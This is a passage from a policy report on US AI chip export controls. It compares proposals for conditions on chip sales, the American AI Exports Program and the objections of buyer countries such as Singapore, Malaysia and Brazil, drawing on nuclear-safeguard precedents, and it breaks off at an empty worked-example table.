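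Burga cites as precedent a 2016 rule in which BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a high standard. The major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard and advertise them as compliant. This shows that firms will adopt a security feature in return for easier exports. It is weaker evidence that a feature on a chip would withstand tampering, because a smuggler would want to defeat the chip's protection, whereas people who send encrypted data want the encryption to work.

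Chipmakers also might not race to qualify. The certificate would allow up to 1,500 extra chips per customer each year, worth about $37 million at the same prices, but Nvidia has few rivals to outdo. The Chip Security Act would instead make protection compulsory. Burga thinks a general mandate could force companies to adopt immature technology, but accepts that one would be reasonable for location checks, which can use functions that advanced chips already have. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could implement them. If Foster is right, a mandate makes sense for location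 checks, and Burga's incentive is more useful for features that still need research.

The proposal would need some rewriting today. BIS never enforced the January 2025 system and removed most of it, including several licence exceptions, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Burga could promise that controls would be no looser than before if the protection failed, because certified chips only kept the old limit. That no longer holds everywhere. Most companies in Malaysia now need a licence for advanced chips, so a licence-free quota there would loosen the controls, and a flaw in the protection would do more damage.

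### What to ask of partner countries

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati agreement included plans to build a five-gigawatt data-centre campus and import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Two Washington think tanks published advice on such sales, the Carnegie Endowment just before the announcement and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) two months after it.

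CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) recommends going ahead with secure data centres in the Gulf, on terms that prevent the host countries from overtaking the United States in AI computing power. CNAS wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, while partners elsewhere get enough capacity for less advanced work. It fears that undemocratic countries with plenty of money and energy could otherwise build frontier-scale data centres faster than America can, but also that too many restrictions would send buyers to China.

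Carnegie looks at the whole export system and compares four replacements for the Biden-era tiers:

- **Revised tiers.** Carnegie prefers this option. Israel, Switzerland and the whole European Union, among others, would join the favoured group, and other countries would have a clearer way in. The licence-free limit would fall from 1,700 H100s per company to about 300, then double each year for three years as chips improved.
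- **An American monopoly.** Licences for every country would keep most chips at home, but would shut American companies out of foreign markets and anger allies.
- **Repeal without replacement.** This would please industry and leave smuggling through third countries unsolved.
- **Separate bargains with each country.** Washington could ask for more in return for chips, but its agencies would have to run dozens of negotiations and decide thousands of licence applications.

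The two differ most on individual deals. CNAS recommends tailored partnerships with Brazil and India as well as the Gulf states. Carnegie also sees a place for deals with important partners, but wants them to rest on general rules because the Commerce and State Departments have limited capacity. Events in the Gulf support Carnegie on this point. According to the online journal Just Security, Washington did not approve large exports to the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain until November 2025, six months after the announcement. Carnegie also predicted that whenever Washington restricted another group of countries, smugglers would move elsewhere, perhaps to Latin America. In November 2026 BIS added Brazil, one of CNAS's proposed partners, to the places where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion.

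Carnegie and CNAS both propose strategic conditions as well as conditions against diversion. Carnegie would press the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries, and CNAS would limit their computing power even if no chips were diverted. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* focuses more narrowly on diversion and would regulate the UAE in two tiers according to how often, and when, chips are diverted. The strategic conditions weaken the argument that safety conditions would ask too much of partners, since analysts who want to keep safety out of the terms are willing to ask for other difficult concessions.

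### Whether a compliant buyer is a safe one

People who favour safety conditions object that a buyer could obey every one of these rules and still train a dangerous model, because nobody would have examined what the model could do. The IAIO plan of Trager and colleagues would therefore license models as well as data centres.

The objection applies even to someone who cares only about adversaries. If an approved company publishes the weights of a model that can help design weapons, a hostile government can download them. The Biden-era system controlled the weights of some advanced models, but only unpublished ones, and BIS removed that control in November 2026. The dangers BIS lists in its rule come from what advanced models can do, and an approved company could build a model with the same abilities.

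Security analysts can answer that it still matters a great deal who the user is. A hostile government may seek the harmful capability on purpose, while an approved company usually has a reputation to lose and a friendly government that can regulate it. This answer is weaker when the buyer is a government. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warns that countries could divert civilian chips to military programmes or use them to strengthen authoritarian rule.

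They can also argue that secure sites and known users are a first step towards safety oversight. A safety inspector needs to know where the large clusters are and who is responsible for them, and needs a right to enter. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted thought it "quite doable" to make exports to foreign data centres conditional on approved locations, screened users and audits, but were more cautious about monitoring what customers run. An exporter could therefore set up much of what safety oversight needs first and add safety requirements later, as in Belfield's phased plan.

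But the tools that buyers accept most easily also reveal the least about how chips are used. The location checks that Burga recommends show roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. CNAS urges Washington to promote privacy-preserving technology to reassure partners about their sovereignty. If governments win agreement by promising never to look at what a data centre is training, they will have to renegotiate that promise before they can oversee safety.

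### Security requirements that serve both aims

Some requirements for data centres are useful whichever aim an exporter has:

| Requirement | Use against diversion | Use for safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection of stored model weights | Makes it harder for foreign spies to steal a model | Makes it harder for anyone to steal a dangerous model |
| Identity checks on customers | Expose front companies | Tell a regulator which developer to question |
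| Inventories and site audits | Reveal missing chips | Show how much training a site could have done |
| Records of computing use | Reveal heavy use by forbidden customers | Reveal training runs large enough to need testing |
| Location checks on chips | Show when a chip may have left the approved country | Help to find clusters that nobody inspects |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Little | Show which models need restrictions |

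Protecting model weights has the clearest double benefit. The Biden-era system would have required trusted data-centre operators to meet baseline security duties from January 2026, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The duties never took effect in practice because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system.

Records of computing use would help a safety regulator most, but they intrude more on customers. Cloud companies already measure use for billing. Tang and Tran explain that a customer can hide a large training run by splitting it among many small rentals. If a customer could split a run among ten clusters, a regulator might have to set its reporting threshold ten times lower, and would then collect data on many more ordinary researchers and businesses. Some members of the working group replied that the threshold could stay high because frontier training uses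 far more computing power than ordinary work. That reply has become less convincing as developers have learned to train capable models with less computing power.

The November 2026 rule already makes some of these records necessary. It applies when a data centre supplies companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries with more computing power in total than about 760 H100s provide. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. An operator with many Chinese customers therefore has to know how much computing power they use and, if it relies on the exemption, what they use it for. A safety regulator would want the same information about every large customer.

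## The case for selling widely on commercial and strategic terms

Nvidia and many officials in the Trump administration think the United States has more to fear from selling too few chips than from selling them on loose terms. They argue that if most of the world builds its AI on American chips, American companies will earn the money and Washington will keep its influence. *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (AI Frontiers, 2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as writing that "Winning the AI race = market share", but disagrees with him. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that America's lead depends on its ability to export AI to allies.

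Supporters of selling widely accept conditions that benefit the seller, such as asking a buyer to invest in the United States or remove Chinese equipment. They object to conditions that mainly reduce sales.

### Why market share might matter more than rules

Much of the value of an AI chip lies in the software around it. Programmers write code for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own programming tools, and a customer that switches to Huawei has to adapt and retest that code and retrain its engineers. Each new customer also adds to the supply of programs and skilled people that attracts others to Nvidia. For the same reason, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends selling hardware, models, software, applications and standards together, so that other countries do not adopt a rival's versions.

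Sales also pay for research. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia spent about $12.9 billion on research and development out of revenue of $130.5 billion. When a company loses foreign customers to a rival, it has less to spend on the next generation of chips and the rival has more.

Supporters of selling widely also fear that strict terms will send buyers to Huawei. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in May 2025 that China would have AI with or without American chips, and that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition would make them stronger abroad. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, warned later that year that China was already selling Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to poorer countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, points to 5G mobile networks, where he says countries bought Huawei's equipment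 because the United States never put together an alternative package.

This camp's main example of burdensome terms was the Biden-era system of January 2025. According to a May 2025 description by the law firm Steptoe, large American cloud companies that wanted general permission to build abroad could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one country of the middle group, and had to keep at least half in the United States. Poland and Israel, both friendly countries, resented being placed in that group. Critics said the rule would push such countries towards China and spoil American companies' investment plans. BIS never enforced the rule, so it is unknown whether those countries would have turned to China.

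The broadest claim is that a country gains more influence by being the supplier than by writing rules. A supplier's engineers install and maintain the system, its models come with its safeguards switched on, and its customers return for upgrades. Rules bind only those who accept them, so a government that rejects American terms and buys from Huawei has accepted no American safety rules, and its engineers deal with a Chinese company instead. This is a serious objection to safety conditions, because a strict condition that most buyers refuse could protect fewer people than a mild condition or no condition at all.

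The same dispute has divided the US government. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) follows a draft BIS rule that American newspapers revealed on 5 March 2026. The draft would have sorted purchases worldwide by size:

| Size of purchase, in Nvidia GB300 processors | What the draft would reportedly have required |
| --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 | A simplified process, probably with customer checks |
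| Above 1,000 | Approval in advance, before the exporter sought a licence |
| More than 200,000 for one company | Security assurances from the host government, and matching investment in American AI |

A White House official told the news site Axios that the draft did not reflect the administration's direction on "encouraging export of the American AI stack". The government withdrew it on 13 March. Three days later the Commerce Department announced the next phase of a programme to promote exports.

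### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the programme in July 2025 by an executive order, and the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, runs it. The detailed terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which invited groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages. A package has to cover five layers:

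1. Hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, networking and cloud services.
2. Systems for preparing and labelling data.
3. AI models.
4. Security for the models and systems.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as health care, education or defence.

An American company with its main place of business in the United States must lead each group. An American subsidiary of a foreign company cannot be the leader. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should come from the United States, though Commerce can accept less. Some groups may need a lower threshold because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. Americans must also own at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the AI model. An open-weight model from a friendly country can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it, but one from a Chinese developer cannot. A group also may not include members, subcontractors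 or local partners controlled from China or another "country of concern".

In exceptional cases, Commerce can let a foreign "national champion" supply most of the hardware, or the models, in a package for its own country, so a package for France could use a French company's models. This is a concession to governments that want their own AI, and it suggests the administration does not expect every buyer to take an all-American stack.

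American diplomats present the chosen packages to foreign governments and companies as a set of options. A chosen group may also get introductions to foreign officials, quicker review of its export licence applications and referrals to federal lenders, but it is not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer.

The rules on eligibility and selection apply to sellers. A buyer does not have to promise to stop buying Chinese equipment, regulate AI or let anyone inspect its data centres, although BIS may attach conditions when it licenses the chips. A buyer cannot use a Chinese-owned company as the package's local partner. Each group must be able to supply all five layers of the package, but the International Trade Administration lets a single sale cover fewer, so a customer can buy the chips without the models.

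Commerce judges a package on its compliance with the programme's rules, how well it serves the executive order's goals, national security, and cybersecurity, but does not ask whether the models are safe. Applicants must describe how they will protect privacy and secure their software, and which cybersecurity standards they will meet. Those standards help keep intruders out of a system, but they don't cover whether the model could help someone design a pathogen or would resist its operator's instructions. The national security criterion includes "other risk-mitigation considerations", which Commerce could read to include dangerous capabilities, but applicants don't have to report any tests for them.

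Companies had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed on 30 June 2026, three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that they were short of staff for the work. Commerce approved the first 33 packages on 16 November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). By then the government had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, following the president's order on terminology. A second round opened on 30 November for companies that want support for a single deal. These companies need not offer every layer.

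Foreign customers still have to choose a package after it is approved. The business software company Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, offers AI agents that run on its own cloud, using its own models or other companies'. A customer would mostly be buying a service and might never own a chip. The largest chip sales have gone through separate agreements between governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), also from November, describes a deal that opened the way for tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

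Some supporters of an AI export programme have doubts about the current one. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If they are right, the government is providing help and getting nothing in return that it would not have had anyway.

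### Whether buyers of chips also take the models

The promised influence depends on buyers of American chips also using American software and models. There is good evidence that buyers keep using American chips and programming tools. Chinese developers have more reason than anyone to avoid American suppliers, yet AI Frontiers reports that they trained 100 of 103 sampled models on American hardware in 2024.

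The same figure counts against the rest of the argument, because all 103 models were Chinese, which means American chips had helped to build competitors to American models. In September 2025 Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular in the world. Many of its users were Western companies running it on American chips. Businesses and governments often prefer open models because they can adapt them and keep their data private, and by late 2025 most of the best ones came from China. A country that buys many Nvidia chips but has no strong developers of its own may well use them to run Qwen.

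AI Frontiers argues that the comparison with 5G misled officials. A country that installs Huawei's 5G equipment has to run Huawei's software on it, whereas an Nvidia chip will run anyone's model. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order, has conceded the point, warning in November 2025 that the United States could build data centres abroad, even with taxpayers' money, and find them running Chinese models. He proposes that American developers operate services in the new data centres themselves, as OpenAI has offered to do for foreign governments, but the programme's rules leave that choice to the customer.

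ByteDance and Alibaba have also rented large numbers of chips sold to Malaysia and other South-East Asian countries. BIS acted against this through the rule on remote access on the same day that Commerce approved the 33 packages. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but BIS exempted companies with American headquarters or parents if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. This keeps the revenue and customer records with American companies and may tie local users to American services more firmly than selling them the chips would.

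### How soon Huawei could replace Nvidia

The threat of losing buyers to Huawei looked weak at the end of 2025. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that Huawei would make 805,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, well short of Chinese demand, and reports that it was not yet exporting any, which contradicts Sacks. Huawei also depended on imports of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an AI processor), which US export controls cover. Analysts expected its chip output to fall in 2026 unless it found more of this memory. Huawei itself did not plan to have a chip matching Nvidia's H200, a 2024 product, before the last quarter of 2027.

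These forecasts are a year old, and a shortage can end. They also cover the market as a whole, so they don't rule out small sales. Huawei could not have supplied the Gulf's planned data centres in 2025, but Beijing could decide to send a friendly government a few thousand chips even while Chinese companies were short of them, and that might be enough for a small country with modest plans. The risk of losing customers is therefore greatest among buyers who need few chips and smallest among those building at the scale of frontier training. Safety conditions aimed at the largest clusters would mainly affect the buyers with the fewest alternatives.

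In China, the policy of selling to keep buyers dependent has had an uncertain start. The administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that BIS had approved licences for that many Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026. This is more than Huawei's estimated output for all of 2025, but the records list the chips as approved, not shipped. Chinese regulators had also discouraged companies from buying an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025. A government that sees dependence as a danger can tell its companies to buy local chips, even if they are worse.

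The revenue argument is also weaker while chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell everything TSMC makes for it, a chip withheld from one customer goes to another, and Nvidia has no less money for research. American AI companies were short of chips in 2025. Foreign sales would matter more to Nvidia's income if supply caught up with demand.

AI Frontiers recommends renting out computing power from data centres in the United States or close allies rather than selling chips. The owner would earn a steady income and could check who its customers were and stop a forbidden training run. Customers could use American models without receiving the weights, so they could not strip out the safeguards. But renting will not satisfy a government that wants its own data centres, because the supplier keeps control.

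### Whether dependence would help with safety conditions later

Someone who cares about AI safety could still support wide sales as a first step. On this view, the United States should win customers and ask for safety rules only after they have built their data centres, trained their engineers and written their software around Nvidia's chips, because switching suppliers would then cost them more than complying.

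This plan resolves an apparent contradiction in the case for wide sales, whose supporters say both that buyers will leave if the terms are strict and that buyers become dependent. Both can be true if the first claim is about new customers, who can compare offers, and the second is about existing customers, who have a lot to lose. But the supplier has leverage only over the next purchase. That leverage is also strongest over hardware, while safety rules concern models. A ministry that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips needs nothing from an American AI developer, so only the chip supplier could press it to have the model tested.

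The seller may also become dependent, because a chipmaker with large foreign sales has more to lose from a dispute and more reason to lobby against new conditions. Officials who have defended wide sales by saying that conditions drive buyers to Huawei would need to explain why a safety rule would not do the same. The draft rule of March 2026 lasted eight days after newspapers revealed it, even though it was a security measure that also offered a benefit to American investors.

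Washington has sometimes imposed limits and conditions on sales despite the fear of losing customers. The November rule put new limits on five countries, including some where Chinese and American cloud companies compete, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment as part of its deal for chips. In both cases the government was acting against China, and it protected American companies from much of the cost. A safety condition would have a better chance if it also limited the cost to American companies, for instance by requiring little more than the tests that leading American developers already run.

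The exports programme offers one way to start without asking buyers for anything. Commerce already decides which models can go into a package, and it could require their American developers to test them for dangerous capabilities first. Buyers would then receive a tested model with their chips. This would raise the standard of what the United States exports, but it wouldn't govern what buyers do, and they could switch to a different model at any time.

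## Buyer states' objections to conditions set by suppliers

Governments that want AI chips tend to accept American terms, but their officials and scholars object to who sets those terms, what monitoring would reveal and how easily a supplier can change its mind. They have mostly been responding to controls on chip diversion, so we can only partly guess how they would react to a demand for AI safety rules.

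### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced its licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. At least three of the five governments responded within two days.

*Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a Singapore government statement that the country does "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce other governments' export controls, but could arrange for American officials to check how companies there use their chips. According to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), BIS had already made one such visit in June 2025, when it inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, a data-centre company now under investigation over the possible diversion of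 chips to China.

Wong was less worried about chip sales that are only booked in Singapore. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue from chip sales, but companies there use only about 1 per cent of the chips. The government is mainly concerned about the chips used locally, and it has asked Washington for "trusted access" on behalf of local users.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data-centre operators should comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the position of data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

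On 1 December, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a different American term, under which chips that American companies make in Malaysia could go only to the United States. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry. But he said it would not accept a term that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold," he said (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

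Anwar's limit roughly matches the distinction between item-specific and full-scope conditions. He accepts that Washington can set terms for American companies and their products, but not for Malaysia's dealings with anyone else. A full-scope safety condition would also cover data centres that run on Huawei chips, so a government that held to Anwar's principle would probably refuse it, even if the safety rules were reasonable.

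Brazil's government said it was assessing the impact of a US rule restricting chip sales to the country, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The rule came during a wider dispute between the two countries' presidents, which Galão (2026), in *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump*, describes as having flared up again after three weeks of relative calm. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, explains that the rule lets Washington approve or refuse each sale by its own security criteria, but is not a general embargo. It could affect a supercomputer that Brazil's federal government plans to buy.

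### Rules that suppliers do not follow themselves

Nuclear buyers objected to suppliers' conditions long before chip buyers did. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, about 120 mostly developing countries that belong to no major military bloc, opposed limiting nuclear sales to countries with an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Bowen reports that they based their legal argument on Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises an "inalienable" right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the "fullest possible" exchange of equipment, materials and information.

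Members of the Non-Aligned Movement that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already accepted comprehensive safeguards, but the Additional Protocol was voluntary. Suppliers that required it for trade would in practice make it compulsory without amending the treaty. Suppliers can answer that Article IV does not oblige any particular country to sell, and that a right to peaceful technology is compatible with having to prove that the use is peaceful. The objection still carried weight, partly because some members of the movement, such as South Africa, also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which needs consensus to change its guidelines.

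Brazil, which is not a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, said in its 2008 National Defence Strategy that it would not accept further restrictions under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on their own disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty also have Additional Protocols, but these do not cover their weapons programmes.

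Chip buyers have a weaker legal case, since no treaty promises anyone access to AI chips. They can still complain of unequal treatment. Singapore's ministries noted the exemption for American companies in a statement reported by Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). BIS can reasonably reply that it can punish an American parent company directly under American law and has fewer ways to reach a Malaysian one. That explains why the rule is convenient for Washington, but a Malaysian company may still lose customers to American rivals while it waits for a licence.

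The safety plans of 2023 and 2024 would answer this objection better than current export controls do, because they would hold supplier countries to the same standards. Supplier countries would have to commit to those standards before asking buyers to do so. A buyer asked to test its models for dangerous capabilities could fairly object if American law did not require the same of American developers.

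### What monitoring exposes

China made the most public accusation about monitoring. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within American limits on sales to China. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to explain itself and hand over documents. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, said Nvidia would have to offer convincing proof of security to win back trust.

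Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, kill switches or spyware, and its chief security officer argued that building them in would help hackers. The Chinese government published no technical evidence for the charge. It had another motive, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

Other buyers could have the same worry with less of an ulterior motive. A location check requires the chip to answer an outside server, and the buyer has to trust that the software involved does nothing else. Nvidia could prove this most convincingly by opening its designs to inspection, but those are trade secrets. In December 2025 the company described monitoring software that customers could choose to install, and said it planned to publish the code. That helps with concerns about tracking, but it would not reassure a buyer about the stronger devices that Belfield and Gomes propose, which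 would disable or weaken a chip that lacked a current permission. A supplier that adopted either idea would be openly building something very like the remote shutdown that China accused Nvidia of hiding.

Customer records are sensitive as well. Brazil hopes to sell computing power to foreign companies. *Data center no Brasil* (Souza) uses a data centre in the state of Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to explain why Washington wants to know who uses chips there. An operator that reports its customers to BIS shows the American government its business, and possibly a rival's. Singapore has also found that the United States does not always reciprocate when it receives information. Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI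 did little to help its own investigations despite repeated requests.

Renting computing power from a supplier country, which some American analysts prefer to selling chips, makes this problem worse for buyers. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the processors needed for AI. Users elsewhere have to send their data abroad, where a foreign company handles it under foreign law.

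A safety condition would probably reveal more about a buyer's work than a diversion condition, because evaluators need to use the buyer's models and may need to see how it trained them. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in 2004, when Brazil screened its uranium centrifuges at Resende from the IAEA, saying that it had commercial secrets to protect. The two sides agreed that inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the whole machines, which was enough to track the uranium. AI evaluators could similarly test a model through its ordinary interface, without copying its weights, and report only whether it passed. But a government that trained a model for its intelligence service might consider even the result secret.

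### Terms that change after the data centres are built

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports 117 approved projects. Their investors had to plan around changing American rules, and they cannot move a half-finished data centre to another country when the terms change. Washington announced limits in January 2025, dropped them in May and brought in the licence requirement 18 months later.

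Cooperating with American export controls gave countries limited protection. Singapore let BIS inspect Megaspeed in June 2025, and Malaysia began requiring permits for re-exports of American AI chips the next month, yet both countries were on the November list.

The clearest example of sudden withdrawal concerns models, not chips. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the British academics Woodward and Rogoyski describe how in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government users in allied countries lost access "without warning and without any contractual remedy". Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a producing country can withdraw access within days, even from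 allies.

Buyers have some protection if a supplier changes its terms, because the chips they already have keep running. They would lose that protection if chips periodically needed renewed permission to keep working. Such a requirement would make a safety condition easiest to enforce, but it would also give buyers the most reason to fear a change of terms.

Suppliers need some freedom to revise conditions. Nobody writing a contract in 2021 could have listed the dangerous capabilities that a safety test should cover in 2026, and BIS had to change its rules to cover remote use. A supplier could apply new conditions only to new orders, as the nuclear exporters did when they exempted contracts signed before their 1992 rule. For chips, such an exemption would lapse within a few years as buyers replaced their equipment.

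### What buyers might accept

Officials in the region have shown some interest in common rules. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, compared AI with aviation, where manufacturers, airlines and international standards bodies share responsibility for safety. Ng reports that Teo would start with a "coalition of the willing" and that she cited a joint call by Singapore, Norway and Finland for practical steps such as reporting safety incidents. Teo was discussing AI risks in general and did not offer to accept such measures as terms for buying chips. Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, a senior American diplomat, said he wanted Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). If Washington means this, Singapore would help write the rules that its companies must follow, though the offer so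 far seems to concern chip diversion more than model safety.

Under an agreed standard, a buyer would know in advance what it has to do. The November rule gives buyers little such guidance. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) observes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five, so Thailand, for example, cannot easily tell what would get it removed from the list.

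A right of appeal would let the buyer dispute a finding before it lost its supply. American law lets a company appeal against a refused licence, but the appeal goes to a senior official in the same department, and a government cannot use it to contest a regulation. A panel with members from both supplier and buyer countries would be more credible but slower. A supplier that suspected that a dangerous model was hidden at a site would want to stop deliveries while the panel deliberated, but the buyer would want them to continue.

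Guaranteed supply would most directly address buyers' fear that the terms will change. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading AI developer negotiate guarantees of access, alongside precautions such as using open-weight models and pooling computing capacity with their neighbours. The nuclear trade has a similar guarantee in the reserve of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019. The IAEA can sell this uranium to a country that has comprehensive safeguards in force and has lost its normal supply through no fault of its own. A stockpile of chips would work less well because the chips would be out of date within a few years. A supplier could instead promise a share of each new generation, or reserve rented computing power for emergencies. Either promise would offer little protection if the supplier alone decided whether the buyer had broken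 the rules, so a buyer would also want a right of appeal.

Gomes's proposal would leave much of the checking to regional organisations. The first inspectors at a Malaysian data centre might then come from ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, instead of from Washington. The regional body could keep customer records and training logs private and tell the supplier only whether the site had complied. Gomes also argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may move risks elsewhere, as users turn to smuggled chips or to suppliers outside Western rules. Regional inspection might keep some of those users within an auditable system.

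Suppliers can reply that a checker close to the buyer may be lenient. A regional organisation depends on its members for money and staff, and its members may all want the same data-centre investment. ASEAN, for example, works by consensus and has a long-standing principle of not interfering in its members' affairs, which would make surprise inspections difficult.

Nuclear exporters have already argued over a regional arrangement of this kind. Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its terms for enrichment and reprocessing technology in 2011, it accepted such an arrangement as a substitute until the buyer had an Additional Protocol. Bowen records the criticisms that this exception implied regional inspections were equivalent to those under an Additional Protocol, and that it might encourage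 other countries to create regional agencies to qualify.

But Brazil and Argentina had been nuclear rivals, so each had good reason to inspect the other's plants closely. The IAEA also carries out its own inspections in both countries. A regional AI inspectorate could similarly let outside inspectors repeat a sample of its checks. This would make leniency easier to detect, but it would also bring back some of the foreign inspectors buyers had hoped to keep out.

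## What a chip condition should cover: the shipment or the buyer's whole AI sector

Nuclear exporters at first asked for inspections only where their goods went. From 1992, they asked for inspections of all the buyer's nuclear material. Chip exporters face the same choice, with more options in between, because a developer can work in several countries at once and use chips it doesn't own.

### Four possible scopes

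A condition could cover the exported chips, the data centre that holds them, all of the buying company's AI work, or all frontier AI work in that company's country.

| Scope | Who makes the promise | What inspectors check | What escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exported chips | The buyer | Where those chips are and what runs on them | All the buyer's other chips |
| Data centre | The operator | Every chip and large customer at the site | Work at other sites |
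| Company | The developer, for its subsidiaries too | All its AI work, on chips it owns or rents | Other companies in the same country |
| Country | The government | Every frontier developer and large data centre under its laws | Hidden sites, exempt military projects, and work abroad unless the law covers it |

Conditions on the chips or the data centre are item-specific, and a condition on the whole country is full-scope. A company-wide condition is full-scope for one developer but does not cover other developers in the country. If an exporter sells chips to one Malaysian developer on these terms, a local rival that bought none is not bound by them.

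A government can bind both companies, but only by passing a law and enforcing it against its own industry. Trager and colleagues accept this and would certify countries. Belfield's agency would also monitor individual firms and data centres, though Belfield says the two plans differ in degree.

American rules already mix these scopes. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies to data centres, but a data centre's customers partly determine whether its chips need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, a customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the customer itself is. A safety condition could use the same test to stop a developer from using a foreign subsidiary to avoid the condition.

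Even a condition tied to the shipped chips needs a rule about what leaves the site. Nuclear safeguards cover the plutonium that a supplied reactor produces, so a chip condition might cover the models that a buyer trains on supplied chips. An exporter could reasonably say that the condition still covers an exact copy of such a model running on Huawei hardware. It is harder to decide whether the condition also covers a new model that a developer trained elsewhere on the original model's outputs.

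### A worked example

Imagine a country whose firms use 105,000 AI chips, each as powerful as an H100. The country and its numbers are invented.

| Chips | Number | Condition on the new chips only | Rule for the whole territory | Rule that also follows developers abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
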